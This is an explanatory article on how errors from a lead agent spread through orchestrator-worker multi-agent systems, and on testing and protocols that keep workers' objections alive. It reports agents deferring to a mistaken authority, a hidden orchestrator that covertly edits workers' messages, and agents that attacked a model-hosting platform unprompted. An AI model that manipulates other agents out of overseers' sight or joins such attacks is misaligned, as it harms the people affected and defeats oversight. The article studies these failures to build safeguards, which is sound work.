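# Protocols for preserving dissent in orchestrator-worker agent systems

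## How a lead agent's error reaches its workers

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a database query, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. A multi-agent system uses several agents on one task. In the orchestrator-worker design, a lead agent (or orchestrator) plans the task, assigns subtasks to the other agents, called workers, and assembles the final result. Each worker carries out its subtask and reports back to the lead agent.

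In an orchestrator-worker system, the lead agent's mistakes can spread unusually far. A propagated leader error is a mistake in the lead's plan, premise or judgment that survives into the workers' output or the final result. Often a worker has information that would expose the mistake, and catching it then depends largely on dissent, which is a worker's or reviewer's stated disagreement with the plan, along with the reason for it. A report containing the sentence "this table has no such column, so step 3 will fail" counts as dissent, whether or not the agent has any conviction behind it.

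Five techniques aim to preserve such objections: collecting workers' answers before they see the plan, assigning agents to argue against or attack the plan, giving a reviewer a veto, opening a channel that bypasses the lead, and rotating the lead role. Each acts at a different point in a run, so it helps to understand the run first.

### One run, from plan to synthesis

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a production system of this kind. When a user submits a question, the lead agent writes a plan and saves it to external memory, because the program cuts off the lead's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The lead then creates workers, typically three to five at a time, and sends each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its subtask. The workers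 search in parallel, evaluate what they find and return their findings. The lead combines these, decides whether to assign more work, and finally passes everything to a separate agent that adds citations.

A lead's error can reach its workers through the brief it writes for each one. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the system as Anthropic described it in June 2025, workers could not coordinate with one another to fix such problems, and the lead could not steer them mid-task but waited for the whole batch to finish.

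*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs like this one by listing which agents can message each other. In the centralized design, each worker can exchange messages with the lead agent but not with other workers. A hybrid design adds links among the workers, a decentralized one removes the lead and connects every agent to every other, and an independent one has no links between agents. In the centralized design, therefore, only the lead receives every report. A worker knows only as much of the plan as the lead put in its brief, and learns of another worker's findings only if the lead passes them on.

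### A migration with a false premise

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a multi-agent system to move its customer data from an old database into a new one. The lead agent's plan relies on every customer ID being unique, because the ID field is documented as unique. But that documentation was written before the company bought a competitor that had also numbered its customers from 1, so about 3,000 IDs now belong to two people each.

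The lead has five workers. The first defines the new tables, using the customer ID to identify each row. The second copies the customer records and is told to overwrite any row whose ID already exists. The third moves the orders and links each to a customer by ID, and the fourth rewrites the application's queries. The fifth writes the acceptance check, which compares the number of distinct IDs in the old and new databases. Only the second worker reads the old customer table row by row, so only it can see the same ID listed with two different names and addresses.

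If the plan goes through, one person in each pair disappears from the new database, and both people's orders end up under a single name. The acceptance check passes because the number of distinct IDs matches. Every worker has followed its brief. The five consistent reports look like confirmation to the lead, but they don't confirm the assumption they all share. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same structure with a single planning error that led to four visible defects.

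The final result does not reliably show how an error like this travelled. An agent that receives an upstream error may reject, revise or adopt it, and Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that quite different mixtures of these responses can lead to the same right or wrong answer. They therefore run each task twice, once with a disturbance and once without, and compare every agent's inputs and outputs. For the migration, that means reading the copying worker's report as well as inspecting the finished database.

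*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a premise spreads between agents when nobody intervenes. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration in one agent's instructions, then counted the share of agents whose output stated or relied on it. Explicit rejections did not count as adoption. They tested CrewAI and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks, with a lead-and-workers layout. A notice planted in the lead reached 100% of agents in both frameworks, compared with 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it was planted in a worker.

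Their model of the spread becomes very simple for a worker that hears only from a lead already committed to the falsehood. Let $s_t$ be the probability that the worker has adopted it after $t$ rounds, $\beta$ the probability that one message from the lead converts the worker, and $\delta$ the probability that a converted worker drops it again. Then

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,s_t + \beta\,(1-s_t).$$

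For the centralized layout, the best fit was $\beta = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0$, which puts adoption at 67% after one message, 89% after two and 96% after three. The zero is worrying because it means the fit needed no recovery. However, the model describes how a plausible falsehood spreads from an agent's standing instructions, where it has unusual authority. It does not cover whether a worker with contrary data would object.

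### Where the objection gets lost

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 88 of them from two systems in which an orchestrator directs the other agents or a manager assembles them. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, and the errors include workers' as well as leads'. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such evidence prevents one. Still, the results suggest that missing information is the smaller part of the problem.

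In the migration, the objection can fail at four points.

A worker may never form an objection to the lead's error. The copying worker meets a repeated ID, applies the overwrite rule and moves to the next row without comparing the names, because nothing in its brief raised the question of uniqueness. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed agents in fixed roles carrying on with their local tasks despite ambiguity, conflict and changed conditions. They also describe centralized systems in which the front-end agent concentrates on turning a request into executable instructions and overlooks what was unclear in it. The workers then receive instructions that show no sign of the ambiguity. One way to address this is to record a worker's independent first answer before it has seen the lead's plan or any other agent's answer. The copying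 worker, for example, could be asked what identifies a customer in this table, and it would have to answer without relying on the plan. Another option is to assign an agent to object. A devil's advocate is an agent told to argue against the current plan whatever its own assessment, and a red-team agent is one told to find concrete failures in the plan, here perhaps by running a query that counts repeated IDs.

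A worker may also form an objection but not report it. For example, a worker copying records may mention duplicates in its intermediate reasoning but report only the number of records copied, because the output format has a field for the count and none for problems. The lead's status may contribute, since agents can give too much weight to a designated leader's view even when the evidence is mixed, a tendency that Huang and colleagues call authority deference bias. An escalation channel addresses this problem by giving the worker a tool to report concerns to a recipient other than the lead agent. Collecting independent first answers also helps, because it records workers' observations before there is a plan to defer to.

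Suppose the worker does report that 3,000 IDs occurred twice and that the later record replaced the earlier one. The lead reads this alongside four reports of no problems, assumes the duplicates are stale copies, and announces that the migration succeeded. The lead is judging an objection to its own plan. A veto lets a reviewer stop a plan or output from moving on, which takes that judgment away from the lead, provided that the program running the agents enforces the veto. An escalation channel sends the objection to a second reader. Rotating the lead role gives the decision to an agent that did not write the plan, although a successor that starts from the old lead's notes may well adopt the same premise.

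Finally, the lead may accept the objection but repair the plan badly. It adds a company code to the customer key so that both people in each pair survive, but still attaches orders by ID alone. Every customer is now present, but the purchase histories are still mixed up. Returning to an earlier checkpoint does not reliably fix such errors. In 56 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would repeat. Delay also increases the amount of work to repair. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2 of a workflow, 1.0 rounds of erroneous material had built up, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. None of the five techniques specifically targets bad repairs. The closest are a veto that applies to the revised plan as well as the original, and a red-team agent that reruns its tests on the new version.

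### What the lead is good for

A system still needs a lead to divide the work so that workers neither overlap nor leave gaps, and to reconcile their results. Anthropic reported that a lead with workers beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. The company was evaluating its own product, and part of the gain comes from using more computation. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as chats, and on a public web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

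In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 configurations of models, designs and benchmarks with equal computing budgets. The value of a lead agent depended heavily on the task. Compared with a single agent, the centralized design performed 80.8% better on financial analysis, where separate workers can study filings, news and operations in parallel, but 50.3% worse on a Minecraft planning task whose steps must be done in order. On average, it succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a single agent and 37.0% for independent agents.

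In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues put error amplification, relative to 1.0 for a single agent, at 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for the decentralized design, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralized. They attribute the centralized design's lower factor to its orchestrator, which cross-checks workers' reasoning before combining it. The independent design is a rather weak baseline because its aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

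These figures use a trace-level factor, which estimates from the tokens in the logs how much extra work comes from failures of coordination between agents. They don't show that a lead cuts wrong answers to about a quarter. Dividing a team's failure rate by a single agent's gives a task-level factor, which ranges only from about 1.1 to 1.3. In the study's regression, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance once the other coordination measures were in the model (p = 0.658).

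A further limit, more important for dissent, is that each design gets one number, which does not separate errors that began with a worker from errors that began with the lead. An orchestrator that checks its workers' reports protects against the workers' errors. The experiment by Xie and colleagues does separate the two kinds of error. In it, the lead's position in the message graph allowed it to hold a worker's falsehood to 10–16% of agents, but also to spread its own falsehood to all of them.

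Weakening the lead has drawbacks, because any route that lets the copying worker's correct objection get past the lead can also let a mistaken one through. If the worker had misread archived rows as live customers, its objection could have halted a sound migration. Adding links between agents also creates more ways for coordination to fail. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the hybrid design, which keeps the orchestrator and lets workers talk to each other, had a coordination-failure rate of 12.4%, against 1.8% for the centralized design. Its overhead relative to a single agent was 515%, against 285% for the centralized design, and its success rate was no better. Lu and colleagues note that removing the orchestrator altogether can leave a system unable to run.

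### Teams that form their own structure

So far the designer has chosen which agent leads, but by late 2026 some teams of agents organize themselves. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and lets them organize themselves to suit the task. The agents that attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams and divided the work unprompted. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem. However, adding agents seems mostly to increase speed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came between one agent and ten, so a team as small as the one in the migration is not obsolete.

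In a self-organizing team, the lead may be whichever agent first proposes a division of labour that the others take up. The copying worker could then warn the orders worker directly, which the centralized design forbids, but the false premise can spread over the same link. Understanding AI raises the possibility of groupthink and notes that the agents in the July attack were mostly clones of one another. Copies of one model plausibly share its blind spots. Because roles may change during the run, there is no fixed lead to bypass or overrule, and the designer has to build a veto or an escalation channel into the software that carries the agents' messages.

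## Testing whether workers object and whether objections survive

Before adding any of the five techniques, a designer needs to know how often the system already catches its lead's mistakes and what happens to the ones it misses. A planted-error test measures both. The tester puts a known mistake into the lead's plan and compares what the agents do with and without it, as in the paired runs of Yu and colleagues. The logs then show where an objection began or stopped.

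For the migration, the tester could take a plan the lead wrote and insert the premise that customer IDs are unique. Keeping the rest of the lead's wording helps, since workers might be more suspicious of an oddly written plan. The program then loads this plan into the lead's memory as the lead's own work, and the lead briefs the five workers from it.

The matching run needs a sound plan, so the tester can either correct the plan to identify customers by company and ID together, or keep the plan and clean the data so that the IDs are unique. Cleaning the data gives a clearer comparison. If the tester also reuses the same briefs, workers read identical instructions in both versions, and over enough runs any extra objections must come from what they found in the table.

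Each version needs many runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The test also needs more than one kind of error. The copying worker can detect duplicate IDs from its own table, but a system that reliably catches those might never catch mistakes that show up only when an agent compares two workers' findings.

### Four stages from error to repair

The four points at which an objection can fail become four stages that a tester can count: noticing, voicing, uptake and repair. The chance of passing all four is

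$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{voiced}\mid\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{taken up}\mid\text{voiced}) \times P(\text{repaired}\mid\text{taken up}).$$

Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous stage. For example, uptake is the share of voiced objections that change the next version of the plan or output.

In a hypothetical test of 200 trials, each with a planted error, workers notice the error in 120 trials and report it in 60 of those. The lead changes the plan in 30 of the 60, and the change works in 18. The four rates are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Their product is 0.09, so the system stops only 9% of the errors even though each stage succeeds at least half the time.

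If a new protocol made workers voice everything they notice, the share of errors stopped would double, but only to 18%. Perfect voicing and perfect uptake together would raise it to 36%. Four equally good stages would each have to succeed about 84% of the time to stop half of the errors.

A protocol can also improve one stage while making another worse. If it encourages workers to report vague suspicions, the voicing rate goes up, but the lead may dismiss more of what it reads, and P(stopped) may hardly change. The tester should therefore compare P(stopped) before and after the change, and use the stage rates to explain any difference. The later rates are also less certain, because fewer trials reach those stages. In the example, the repair rate comes from 30 trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 75%.

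Noticing is the hardest stage to log. The copying worker's intermediate reasoning may mention repeated IDs, but a model can detect a conflict without writing it down, and an agent that yields to the lead may still represent its first premise internally. After the run, the tester can give a copy of the worker its full history and ask whether anything in the table conflicted with the plan. The question may prompt the copy to re-examine the data, so this method probably overestimates how often workers notice conflicts, while the written reasoning probably underestimates it.

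The formula also leaves out errors that a worker fixes without reporting them. If the copying worker keeps both rows despite the overwrite rule, it saves the customer records without dissenting. The tester should count such cases separately, because the lead is still working from the false premise and may pass it to the worker moving the orders.

### Objections to sound plans

A worker that objects to every plan would score perfectly on noticing and voicing. The runs with sound plans can expose this through the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans a worker objects to. Recording how many of these objections change the plan is also useful, since a lead that changes a correct plan may break it.

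False alarms matter more when most plans are sound. If 50 of 1,000 plans contain an error, the noticing and voicing rates from the example give the lead 15 correct objections. If workers also object to 2% of the 950 sound plans, the lead receives 19 mistaken objections, and 44% of the total are correct. If perfect voicing doubled the correct objections to 30 but raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, the lead would receive 95 mistaken ones, and only 24% of the total would be correct. The lead could then reasonably discount objections, which would reduce uptake of the correct ones too.

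### Separating conformity from ordinary changes of answer

Language models often change their answers when simply asked again, so a worker that drops an objection after reading the lead's plan has not necessarily conformed. Conformity means changing an answer because of what other agents said rather than for a better reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control for the effect of asking again.

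In one experiment, five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions. It saw only its own earlier answer in the first, the other copies' answers as well in the second, and their answers and reasoning in the third. All three conditions started from the same first answer and ran in parallel, so nothing a copy read in one could affect another.

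Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when asked again with no information from peers. Seeing peers' answers raised this to 46.9%, and seeing their reasoning raised it to 50.6%. Without the no-peer baseline, researchers might have attributed the whole 46.9% to peer influence. Hao and colleagues counted a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when asked again alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. Agents did this in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where they had kept their answer when asked again alone.

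Even this stricter figure probably includes some chance changes, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, identical calls to the model gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. A neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. A tester should therefore repeat the no-peer condition several times and use the same wording in every condition. The tester also has to measure the baseline on the model in use, because on MMLU-Pro it ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

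Conformity sometimes helped. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 spoiled a right one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In a separate experiment that fixed the peers' answers in advance, accuracy depended heavily on how many of the four peers were right: 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer helped little, which is discouraging for a system where only the copying worker has seen the duplicates.

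The researchers used a prompt that encouraged independence on the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to switch to a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A protocol that only makes agents less likely to change their answers can therefore reduce conformity without reducing errors.

The experiment used equal peers and a single round of exchange, so it provides little evidence about a mistaken lead, but its control is easy to reuse. In the migration, the tester would ask the copying worker what identifies a customer in this table, then ask again under three parallel conditions: with only its own earlier answer, with the lead's conclusion, and with the lead's conclusion and reasons. A fourth condition could attribute the same conclusion and reasons to another worker. If the copying worker abandons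 its answer more often when they are attributed to the lead, the difference measures the effect of the lead's position.

The condition with reasons is especially important because a lead's plan usually comes with some. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o a peer's wrong answer in 500 cases chosen because the model seemed susceptible. It adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the answer appeared alone and 87.0% of the time when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted fewer wrong answers overall, but explanations raised their rates too. The selection of cases inflates the absolute rates, and the answers with explanations were longer as well as more persuasive. Still, workers may find a lead's mistake harder to resist when it is well argued than when it comes as a bare instruction.

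### The effect of seniority

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of authority in a five-step clinical pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next. The first agent adds risk scores to a patient's case, and the second applies the medical guidelines and proposes the correct treatment. The third plays a senior clinician with strong biases and recommends a wrong treatment. An auditor then checks for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and a summarizer issues the final plan.

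The researchers changed only what the auditor and summarizer were told about the clinician. When their prompts did not present the clinician as an authority, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the prompts emphasized the clinician's experience, the plan was wrong in all ten, even though those prompts also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken. The auditor and summarizer both had the correct proposal available but abandoned it.

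Results this uniform are strong evidence about one pair of prompts, but they only weakly indicate how often authority misleads agents in general. The auditor also had little room to object, because its instructions restricted it to procedural checks and discouraged new clinical reasoning. The clinician was a colleague in a sequence and could not assign tasks. A real lead can, and its workers may see no competing proposal, so deference could well be stronger there, though the experiment does not measure this.

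*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis, uses a much larger sample and a simpler task. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. They then saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. A copy "deferred" if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's. The methods chapter gives 50 trials per condition, but the results table reports about 500.

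With equal status, the two copies deferred in 42.5% and 44.1% of trials. When one was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior deferred in 59.2% and the senior in only 24.1%. This gap of 35 percentage points is more trustworthy than either comparison with the equal-status pairs, because both copies in a pair face the same disagreements. The copies received their roles before making their first ratings, so different roles may have produced more initial disagreement and therefore more chances to defer. No copy rated the review again without seeing a partner's rating, so some apparent deference is ordinary variation.

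For an orchestrator-worker system, the senior's behaviour matters at least as much as the junior's. Compared with equal status, the senior's deference fell by 18 points and the junior's rose by 15. If a lead responds similarly, its role discourages workers from objecting and also makes the lead less likely to accept the objections they do raise. A protocol aimed only at workers would then address only the first problem.

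The wording of the roles seems to have driven the effect. In Barkett's earlier pilot, credentials and descriptions of expertise produced a gap of 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The larger gap appeared after the prompts stated whose judgment should take precedence. This looks more like following instructions than respecting status. Designers can therefore write a brief that says the lead decides who does what, without implying that the lead is right about the contents of a table.

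The thesis also reports that a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, deferred in about 78% of trials when its partner was GPT-4.1-nano and the two had equal status. Barkett attributes this to the difference in capability, but GPT-4.1-nano, the stronger model, deferred in 76% of the same trials, which fits that explanation poorly. Another possible explanation is that two different models disagree more often than two copies of one model, and a model can defer only when it disagrees with its partner.

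*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations, in which an agent labelled "General Public" and an agent with one of nine authoritative labels, such as Judge, Leader or Expert, discussed which of two texts was better over 12 turns. The study used 80 examples from the FairEval dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat, and measured how often the General Public agent agreed with the authority's first verdict. With a Leader on FairEval, agreement rose between the first and fourth turns from 81.3% to 96.3% for DeepSeek R1, and from 62.5% to 68.8% for GPT-4o.

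Rising agreement does not by itself show deference, since two GPT-4o agents that were both labelled "General Public" also converged, from 91.3% to 98.8%. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues kept the text of such conversations and changed only the second agent's label. With the label "Leader", GPT-4o's initial agreement on FairEval was 70.0% rather than 91.3%. They conclude that authorities hold their position while ordinary agents remain flexible, so the ordinary agent changes its position more. That would fit the senior's reluctance to revise in Barkett's thesis. But for DeepSeek R1 on Topical-Chat, initial agreement was 86.7% with or without the Leader label.

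The researchers deliberately chose a task with no correct answers so that agents would not converge simply because one of them was right. As a result, the study can't show whether deference caused errors. The GPT-4o authorities often gave both texts the same score, and when they did, the ordinary agent did not follow them. So if a lead's brief asks the copying worker what identifies a customer without giving the lead's own answer, the worker may have less to defer to.

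A central agent can also give way too easily. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a moderator heard ten agents debate how to fix an overheating phone. Engineers had found a software bug and recommended a patch, while analysts relied on customer reviews and recommended slowing the processor. The moderator abandoned its initial preference in 75% of runs when seven engineers correctly opposed it, and in 100% when seven analysts wrongly opposed it. With only four runs per condition, the difference means little, but in both cases the moderator usually yielded to the majority. The copying worker in the migration would also be outnumbered, with four colleagues reporting no problem. How a senior agent treats a lone dissenter also affects whether workers need a way to report past the lead.

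### A team that found the planted errors

Fukui (2026) reports a contrary result in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*. Teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, reviewed the specification for a fictional employee-wellness platform. Some teams had a visible leader and some had none. In the rest, a hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as automatic policy updates.

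The specification contained a contradiction between real-time and once-a-day processing, a database query open to attack, and behavioural tracking with an opt-out that was hard to find. Across 125 runs under the three structures, the teams found the tracking problem every time, the contradiction in 99.2% of runs and the unsafe query in 98.4%. On this evidence, having a leader did not stop agents running on a capable model from noticing and discussing faults.

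The headline figure is less impressive because of how the discussions were scored. A program searched them for keywords, and it also registered at least one error in all 60 runs where the specification contained no planted error, a false-alarm rate of 100% on the "at least one" measure. The keyword counts are better evidence. Terms related to the contradiction appeared 7.1 times per run when the error was present and 1.2 times when it was absent, and terms related to the unsafe query appeared 10.6 and 2.9 times. The teams probably found these two errors, though the exact rates are uncertain. Terms for the tracking problem were common both with the error and without it, at 28.6 and 20.5 per run.

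The task was also easier than the copying worker's. Every agent could read the document containing the errors, and their job was to review it. No leader had proposed the faulty design or told the team to build it. The experiment therefore tests whether agents notice errors when asked to look for them, not whether a worker would interrupt its own subtask to challenge the lead. That difference could explain why the result seems to conflict with the one from the clinical pipeline, where a senior figure had already taken the wrong side.

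The choice of model may matter too. In pilot runs with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the share of teams finding at least one error fell from 89% to 62% to 11% over three rounds of eight or nine runs each. No team found the contradiction. Fukui suggests that the social side of the discussion distracted the model from careful reading. But every pilot used multiple agents, so the results can't separate the effect of working in a group from the difficulty of the document, and the samples are tiny. The pilots are little more than a reason to repeat a planted-error test after switching to a cheaper model.

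Fukui's main claim is that hidden orchestrators distort agents' internal states even when their output looks perfect. The evidence is a "dissociation index" from a different task, in which an automated facility makes increasingly coercive demands on a group living together. The index is

$$DI = z(\text{private share}) + z(\text{protective words}) - z(\text{sexual words}),$$

where the private share is the proportion of actions that agents took in a private monologue channel, and $z$ expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its mean. Under a long set of ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than teams with a visible leader, with 25 runs of each.

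This is weak evidence about internal states. The hidden orchestrator was prompted to work behind the scenes, so its heavy use of the private channel may just be compliance. On the reported averages, that one agent accounts for roughly half of the difference in private share between the two kinds of team. The workers' private share also rose, from 5.4% to 11.2%, but more private text is not evidence of distorted thinking. The keyword terms are stranger, since a team that protests against mistreatment in protective language scores as more dissociated. The index comes from the coercion scenario and the error rates from the code review, so Fukui never observed distorted states and perfect output in the same run. Fukui does acknowledge that "internal states" here means keyword measures.

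A more direct way to test for dissent is to plant an error and compare what a worker's tools returned with what its report contained. If evidence of the error appears in the tool output but not in the report, the tester knows that the lead never received it, whatever the worker's internal state.

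## Collecting independent answers before the plan is shown

When workers first answer independently, the copying worker in the migration examines its table before it is briefed to treat customer IDs as unique. If it later defers to the plan, its findings are still on record.

### The procedure

The program that runs the agents first sends each worker the user's request and access to its share of the data, without the plan. Subtasks need careful wording because they can reveal the plan's premise. For example, "Copy the records and overwrite any row whose ID already exists" implies that a repeated ID means a repeated customer. "Here is the old customer table. What identifies a customer in it?" covers the same data but leaves that question open. The lead still has to decide which worker looks at what, but dividing the work by data source reveals less of the plan than dividing it by step.

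The lead is a poor choice to write these questions. It would not ask whether IDs are unique, because it already assumes they are. It is safer for the designer to prepare a fixed list for each kind of task. For a database, the list might include what identifies a row, which values repeat or are missing, and where the data contradicts the documentation.

Each worker then records its answer, its reasons and the facts that only it has. A worker can't tell what the others know, but the program has a record of the files and tools it gave to each, so it can ask for anything relevant in sources that no other worker can open. The copying worker might write: "The ID alone does not identify a customer. About 3,000 IDs occur twice, and in the 20 pairs I compared, the names and addresses differed. I did not check the orders." Without the last sentence, the lead might assume that the orders were fine.

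The program stores these records where no agent can edit them, and only then reveals the plan. It asks each worker to list the points where the plan differs from its first answer, because a worker asked only "Do you agree with the plan?" can say yes without going back to its table. For each point, the worker either keeps its answer or withdraws it and gives the evidence that changed its answer. If the copying worker withdraws its answer because the documentation describes the field as unique, anyone comparing the two records can see that it found nothing new in the table.

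The lead receives the differences together with the first answers. The procedure mainly helps with noticing and voicing, two of the four stages from error to repair. It gives the lead better information but no new reason to act on it, so uptake may not improve.

Two older methods for human groups have a similar structure. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. In nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced around 1970, people sit in one room but write down their ideas in silence. They then read the ideas out in turn, discuss them and rank them privately. Participants in both methods react to each other's answers, whereas workers in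 an orchestrator-worker system react to a plan from the agent that assigns their work, so they may have more reason to defer to it.

### How much to withhold

A lead that has already solved the problem can easily leak its solution into a worker's brief. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) avoids this with a lead that never attempts the problem. The lead can assign a worker to solve the whole problem using an approach it names, or to compare several solutions and write a better one. It can also propose a solution as final, which a checker then tries to refute. A worker solving the problem from scratch sees only the problem and a short directive from the lead, whose prompt forbids it to state or hint at an answer.

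On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set written by experts, ODSA scored 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points higher than a single call to the same model. When Meng and Zhang removed the directives and gave workers only the problem, accuracy stayed the same for one model, fell by 3.3 points for another and rose by 7.3 for the third. With only 50 questions, these results give little reason to prefer either version. A designer can reasonably give workers only the problem by default and add a directive when they would otherwise all take the same approach.

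ODSA is also an easier setting than the migration. Every worker attempts the whole problem, so the lead doesn't have to divide it, and the lead has no solution of its own to defend.

A system can also hide agents' answers from each other at first, then limit which ones each agent sees. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, DEAR, for debates between equal agents. The agents first answer independently. A text encoder then measures how similar their conclusions and reasoning are, and a small trained network selects which responses each agent will read in the next round. A second network adjusts how random each agent's next output will be.

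DEAR averaged 73.7% on four question-answering tests using the open model Qwen3-8B, compared with 68.2% for a majority vote without discussion and 65.5% for a debate in which every agent read all the others. In a separate comparison, agents did worse when they read all of their peers or none of them than when they read a selection. However, the networks learned from questions with known answers, which a one-off migration doesn't have. A designer could still select peers with a fixed rule, such as showing one worker's record to another only if both subtasks use the same field. The worker moving the orders would then read about the duplicate IDs, while the one rewriting queries could finish its first answer without seeing them.

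### What a majority is worth

If several workers can answer the same question from the same information, the program can also count their first answers. Suppose five workers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837,$$

so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

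Now suppose that in half of all cases one shared draw decides all five answers, perhaps because the workers misread the same sentence. In those cases the group is no better than one worker, and overall accuracy falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.837 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.768,$$

or 77%. Each worker is still right 70% of the time, so testing workers one by one would not reveal the problem. Three workers with independent errors would do slightly better, at 78%.

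The shared draw reduces the value of agreement even more than it reduces accuracy. Five independent workers are unanimously wrong in about 0.25% of cases, and their unanimous answers are right 99% of the time. With the shared draw, they are unanimously wrong in 15% of cases, and their unanimous answers are right only 74% of the time. In that case, a lead that treats five matching answers as nearly certain would be badly overconfident.

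Copies of one model are likely to share errors because they have the same weights, and so the same gaps in knowledge and habits of interpretation. Sampling adds some randomness, but every sample comes from the same distribution. If the model tends to get a question wrong, adding copies makes a wrong majority more likely. For example, five independent workers that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

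Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, the company asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself. Both results suggest that copies of a model tend to make the same choices in similar situations, though neither measures shared errors.

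Giving the copies different personalities may not help much. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested three copies of Qwen2.5-14B prompted as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. On 100 school mathematics problems, the average similarity of their written reasoning was 0.888 out of a maximum of 1, and the three texts had an effective dimension of 2.17 out of 3. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a text encoder will score three explanations of the same problem as similar even if one contains a mistake that the others avoid.

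Using different models makes it more likely that their errors will differ. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least one of the four was right on 95.5% of questions, while the best single model scored 85.9%. The group's final answer was right on 87.4%, so on about 8% of questions the group was wrong even though at least one model had given the correct answer. Storing the first answers would let a later reader recover some of these.

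### How exposure changes answers

Tian and colleagues also tested what happens when agents can see a vote in progress. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and normally could not see how the others had voted. When the researchers showed agents the votes so far and the reasons for them, the answer that received the first vote won on 67.8% of questions, up from 54.1%. Some agents cited the existing majority as a reason for their vote. Early votes thus gained influence, which would probably favour the lead in an orchestrator-worker system. The reported results do not show whether showing the votes made the group less accurate, since the first vote often goes to a correct answer.

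Telling agents which model had written each answer raised the share of ties from 14.1% to 23.2%, largely because agents voted for their own answers more often. The program should probably leave names off workers' records when it passes them around.

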